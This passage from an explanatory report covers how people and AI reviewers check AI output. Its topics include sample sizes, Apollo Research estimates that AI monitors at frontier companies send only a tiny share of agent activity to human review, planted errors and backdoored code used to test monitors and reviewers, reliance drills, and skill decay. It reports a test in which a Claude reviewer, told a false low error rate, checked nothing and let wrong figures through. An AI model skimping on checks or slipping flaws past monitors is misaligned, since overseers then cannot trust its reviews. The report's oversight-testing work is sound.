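Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.3%, well under the threshold, would get through 352 drafts without an error only about 35% of the time. A company that finds one error can extend the sample to about 560 drafts and still reach the same confidence if it finds no more. But it can't restart the count after every error until it gets a clean run, because with enough attempts a bad system will eventually produce one.

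The calculation also assumes that the people doing these checks find every error. If they noticed only 60%, the company would need 588 clean checks instead of 352. In Lijo's model, finding 95% of the errors in a draft takes about 15 minutes, so checking 352 drafts would take nearly 90 hours.

The model also assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs never introduce new errors, and that there are no false alarms. The worker knows the AI's true error rate, decides in advance how long to check, and takes full account of an error's later consequences, although these often fall on someone else. The detection formula assumes a steady search that never runs out of places to look. Lijo found that with other detection curves the formula for checking time no longer holds, and the rate of escaped errors changes somewhat with the AI's error rate. With any curve, though,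 workers who overestimate the AI's reliability never check more or let through fewer errors than workers who know its true error rate.

Such overconfidence is worse than the opposite mistake. If errors are frequent enough, someone who believes the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it is saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft in Lijo's example, but loses about 33 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Someone who believes it is wrong ten times as often as it is loses only about 7 minutes.

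Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs of nine financial figures that an AI had supposedly drafted, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. Reviewers who were told the true rate checked every brief and let no errors through. When the AI was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of another 40 reviews, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The test used one model following costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people. But it suggests that companies shouldn't give AI reviewers an error rate that nobody has measured.

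A clean sample also applies only to the kind of task it came from and the version of the AI that did the work. A company that stops checking altogether will not notice when either changes, so it makes sense to keep checking a small random share of outputs.

### What people review at AI companies

AI companies themselves have far more AI activity than people could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity inside these companies reaches dedicated human safety review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore read about one record in a million or fewer. At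 OpenAI, the published figures imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' sessions were escalated for review.

These are estimates from voluntary reports that use different measures, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. They also leave out the reading engineers ordinarily do when an agent works for them. AI monitors check nearly all of the activity, so this is large-scale risk-based review, and its value depends on what the monitors miss.

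A random sample of the records that the monitors didn't flag could measure this, just as lawyers sample the documents that their software set aside. But it wouldn't work well for rare problems. If people read 2,400 unflagged records and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that problems occurred in fewer than about 0.125% of them. Among 50 to 100 million records a week, that could still mean 62,000 to 125,000 problems, about as many as the monitors flag. To rule out a rate of one in a million, people would have to read about three million records. Random samples are therefore useful for tracking common faults, such as careless code or overstated results, but a company looking for rare sabotage has to rely on monitors and test them in other ways.

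### Auditing what researchers understand

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors sample people's understanding as well as the AI's output. An auditor would choose a piece of research that AI helped produce, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible would then have to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without AI to answer for them. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could.

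They argue that the need is growing because people comment less on the code they review. In 2,135 public code repositories, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell between early 2024 and mid-2026, to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. Fewer comments may mean less attention, but reviewers could also be moving their discussions elsewhere.

Auditors could choose some work because it is important or shows signs that nobody looked at it closely. Bodkin and colleagues want a portion chosen at random, so that results are comparable over time. Auditors may normally drop a planned audit if the early evidence looks good, but they may not drop one chosen at random, because the random results would then no longer represent the work as a whole.

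If a share $f$ of all work would fail an audit, the chance that $k$ random audits find at least one failure is $1-(1-f)^k$. This table gives the number of audits needed.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| **10%** | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| **25%** | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits in a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal the problem at a company where 25% of the work is poorly understood. This assumes that the audits are independent and that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, the company would need 29 audits for the same certainty. Seventeen audits are also too few to measure the failure rate precisely, since finding no failures is compatible with a rate of up to about 16%.

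Bodkin and colleagues also expect researchers to understand their work better if they know it might be audited, because experiments have found that people check automated advice more when they feel accountable for the decision. If they are right, auditing a sample would also protect outputs outside it. One reason for doubt is that the lawyers who filed invented citations kept doing so after judges had questioned their earlier ones, though being questioned about a past filing is different from knowing that someone will check the next one. No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Researchers who can explain a piece of work may also still have missed an error in it.

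## Testing reviewers with planted errors

To estimate an AI's error rate from a random sample, a company has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by putting known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Many airports already test their security staff this way.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers inspect X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the officer raises the alarm, then tells them the threat was fictional. Airports use each officer's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch, to find out who is struggling (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection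 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they can screen bags again.

The published evidence that the system improves detection is encouraging but thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. Officers also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it may have better training or management anyway, and much of the performance data is classified, so outsiders can't examine it.

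At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates how well they find real ones, because some of the images look fake, and an officer who learns to spot bad editing will score well without getting better at finding weapons. The researchers had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with a bag.

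By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but the gap is large enough that a high hit rate on projected images isn't very reassuring.

### People miss more when there is less to find

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target was present.

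| Share of images containing a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 7% |
| **10%** | 16% |
| **1%** | 30% |

Participants almost never reported a target that wasn't there (0.03%).

Professionals show the effect too. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports it in airport screeners. Over nine months, researchers also slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%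 of the time.

People who review a good AI's output are in the same position. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates in the table. Out of 10,000 outputs, the number of errors they miss falls from 160 to 30. The better AI is still well worth having, but if the reviewers had stayed as alert as before, they would have missed only 16. Checking a contract or a piece of code is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ.

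### Better detection or a lower threshold

Reviewers can miss more errors for two reasons. They may be worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or they may need stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two with a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 64% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of right ones has a $d'$ of 2.0. If planted errors raise detection to 83% and false alarms to 15%, $d'$ is still 2.0, so the reviewer has only become more willing to flag outputs. If detection rises to 83% and false alarms stay at 5%, $d'$ is 2.6, so the reviewer has become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

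When targets are rare, people seem mainly to raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) but barely changed sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the threshold, which may mean that unimpressive results went unpublished.

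Among 1,000 outputs of which 10 are wrong, lowering the threshold would lead the reviewer whose $d'$ stayed at 2.0 to catch about two more errors but raise about 100 more false alarms.

The evidence on whether planted targets do more than this is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

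Becker and colleagues got a better result in their first experiment, in which 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers either mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T or inserted a burst of 50 in which half did, and showed students the right answer after each extra image. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In a later experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. But false alarms were so rare throughout that the researchers couldn't calculate $d'$, and they say that harder tasks might produce more.

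The students improved only on the kinds of target the researchers planted. When they had to look for both Ts and Os and every planted image contained a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked more often at shapes resembling the frequently planted target, which may explain the result. A company that plants only invented citations might therefore train its reviewers to check citations without making them any better at spotting bad arguments.

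Feedback also has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted further when people got feedback after every image, presumably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. A review tool that confirmed every correct approval could have the same effect. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on planted cases, especially missed ones, but found that planting helped even without feedback, because people came to expect more targets.

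Keeping reviewers alert therefore takes many planted errors. Becker's students had a fifth more images to search, and when every extra image contained a target, the share with one rose from 10% to 25%. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss takes far fewer planted errors.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an organisation secretly makes its AI system give bad advice and checks whether the user rejects it. The paper defines over-reliance more narrowly than most researchers do, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A drill therefore needs mistakes that a competent employee would normally avoid.

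A tester can write the errors by hand or prompt the model to produce them. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer to a medical exam question and make it as convincing as possible. The model attributed a patient's heart sounds to the wrong condition, although it usually answered the question correctly without that instruction.

Their main example is AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. About one email in a thousand would contain a small but important planted medical mistake. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would block it, tell them what they had missed and record a possible case of over-reliance. Doctors could suspend the drills when something was urgent, and a hospital where many doctors failed could run a training course. The simulation in which doctors left two-thirds of flawed drafts uncorrected suggests that many would fail.

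At a rate of one in a thousand, a doctor who sent 20 such emails a day would meet four or five planted errors a year, far too few to judge that doctor fairly. A hospital with 200 doctors would collect about 900 results a year, enough for a good estimate of the overall detection rate. The planted errors would also be too rare to make doctors expect more mistakes, so any improvement would have to come from the feedback.

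Hunter and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Employees may grow anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment. They may start rejecting good advice, or switch to a chatbot that their employer doesn't monitor. Drills during real work are more realistic, but in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, it is never safe for an AI to mislead its user, so the drills have to stay in a training environment. Companies already run similar drills when they send their staff fake scam emails.

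Hunter and colleagues suggest testing drills in a trial with about 150 medical students answering 50 to 100 questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted mistakes, with feedback. If the third group over-relied less on the remaining questions without losing accuracy overall, that would be evidence that drills work. But an hour is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

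### Planted errors in AI research and code

Researchers have since planted errors to test AI reviewers as well as people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms.

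At AI companies, automatic monitors choose most of what safety reviewers see, so a test of the reviewers alone would leave out the flaws that monitors fail to flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout AI agents' work and measuring the share that gets past the monitors and reviewers combined. If the monitors flagged 80% of the planted flaws and the reviewers caught 60% of those flagged, 52% would get through.

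Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who work behind these monitors. In a similar experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands swapped into their permission prompts, but they were not a company's own safety reviewers.

### When the automatic checker stops working

Testing reviewers only with their usual tools can hide weak checking skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff check work with an automatic checker that sometimes fails. Staff keep their skill through training and by doing some of the work manually, which both cost money. A better checker leaves fewer errors for extra human skill to catch while it is working, so an organisation with a very good checker has less reason to pay for practice.

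The table gives their simulated results for a failure that comes after a long period without one, assuming that staff wrongly flag 5% of correct work.

| Checker | Manual practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Least informative** | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| **Intermediate** | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| **Most informative** | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

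In this version of the model, the organisation with the best checker pays for all the harm its errors cause, and dropping the practice is still its cheapest choice, so it is not being careless. It also misses fewer errors in the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Those averages imply that the checker is out of action about a fifth of the time. The problem is the first few periods after the checker fails, which matter most if the event that breaks it also causes errors, or if someone deliberately waits for it to fail.

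These results come from a model, not from measurements of any organisation. The fall in colonoscopy detection after clinics introduced AI is consistent with the model, but something other than lost skill may explain it. The result also depends on the checker substituting for human skill, and some tools instead make an expert's judgment more valuable. Cheap training that replaces the lost practice would shrink the gap.

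It is too late to start training people after the checker has failed. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the job requires. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors at any time adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker and nothing for the other two. During a failure, that organisation could also accept more false alarms. Flagging 20% of correct work instead of 5% would raise the share of errors it catches from 21.5% to 50.6%. Stopping the work until the checker is back may be better still.

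### Measuring skill with planted errors

Planted errors can be used to measure most of the quantities in this model. Testers take work that someone has already verified, plant errors in part of it, and score both missed errors and false alarms. Gan and Gan use the square of $d'$ because, in their model, the contributions of independent sources of evidence then add up.

| Question | What to measure |
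|---|---|
| **How skilled are people by themselves?** | Their $d'^2$ without the checker, minus that of people without the specific training |
| **How much does the checker help them?** | The difference in their $d'^2$ with and without it |
| **Do they use it well?** | The checker's own $d'^2$ on the same cases, compared with how much it helps them |
| **How fast does their skill fade?** | Repeated tests without the checker, alongside records of practice and training |
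| **Has the checker quietly got worse?** | Its $d'$ on new cases from current work |

In the organisation with the intermediate checker, reviewers catch 50.0% of errors without it and 91.1% with it, which gives $d'^2$ values of 2.71 and 8.96. The difference, 6.25, equals the checker's $d'^2$ when used alone, so reviewers are making full use of it. If they caught only about 80% with its help, they would be doing no better than the checker alone. That could be because they were deferring to it (automation bias) or because their own judgment only repeated what the checker already detects.

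The tests need to be fairly large. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of $d'^2$ is about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish this organisation's 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors without the checker, but not to detect the loss of skill from one period to the next, which is only about 0.37.

Some industries already require practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers, with regular tests and a minimum amount of checking without the AI, based on how many errors they have to catch, not on hours. The employer also has to record the practice. After the US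 aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, government auditors found that the regulator could not tell how often they did.

### Costs and blind spots

Checking planted errors takes little of reviewers' time if the only aim is measurement. A company whose reviewers check 5,000 outputs a month could plant 50 errors and add 1% to their work. If they caught 30 of the 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 46% and 72%. Preparing the errors may take longer than reviewing them, because someone has to verify each output first. Otherwise, when a reviewer objects to an output, it may be unclear whether they caught the planted error or a real one.

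The review tool should automatically remove planted errors whatever the reviewer decides, so that customers don't receive errors the company made on purpose. Hunter's email system does this by blocking the message. Removal is difficult if people can copy the output into another program. Planting bugs in shared code is especially risky because a colleague may build on one before anyone removes it.

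Staff may resent being deceived, but the company can tell them that it plants errors without saying when. Telling them needn't spoil the test, since airport security officers know that some of the threats they see are fictional, and planting seems to work partly by making people expect more targets. Using the scores to discipline people is harder to defend, because someone who sees five planted errors a year and misses three may have been unlucky.

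Reviewers also need to know afterwards which errors were planted, or they may lose trust in the AI, as Bainbridge warned. Airport officers have no reason to blame the X-ray machine for a projected gun, but a reviewer who never learns that a mistake was planted will think the AI is less accurate than it is and may reject more of its correct work.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and find 12 real ones. The company would estimate that there were 20 real errors. But if the real ones are harder to notice and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 40. A company can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its AI has made, including ones that customers reported or a second reviewer found in a random sample, but it can't copy kinds of mistake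 that nobody has noticed. The planted errors should include omissions, which both Litvak's AI reviewers and the doctors editing drafted messages had trouble with.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Hunter and colleagues quote its reference to people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", which is the problem these tests measure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

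Article 14 doesn't require planted errors or any other test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A company might try to comply by warning its reviewers about automation bias, although telling people to verify made no difference in Skitka's study. A record of how many planted errors the reviewers caught would be much better evidence of effective oversight. It would also show every error they missed, which may be one reason for a company not to keep one.
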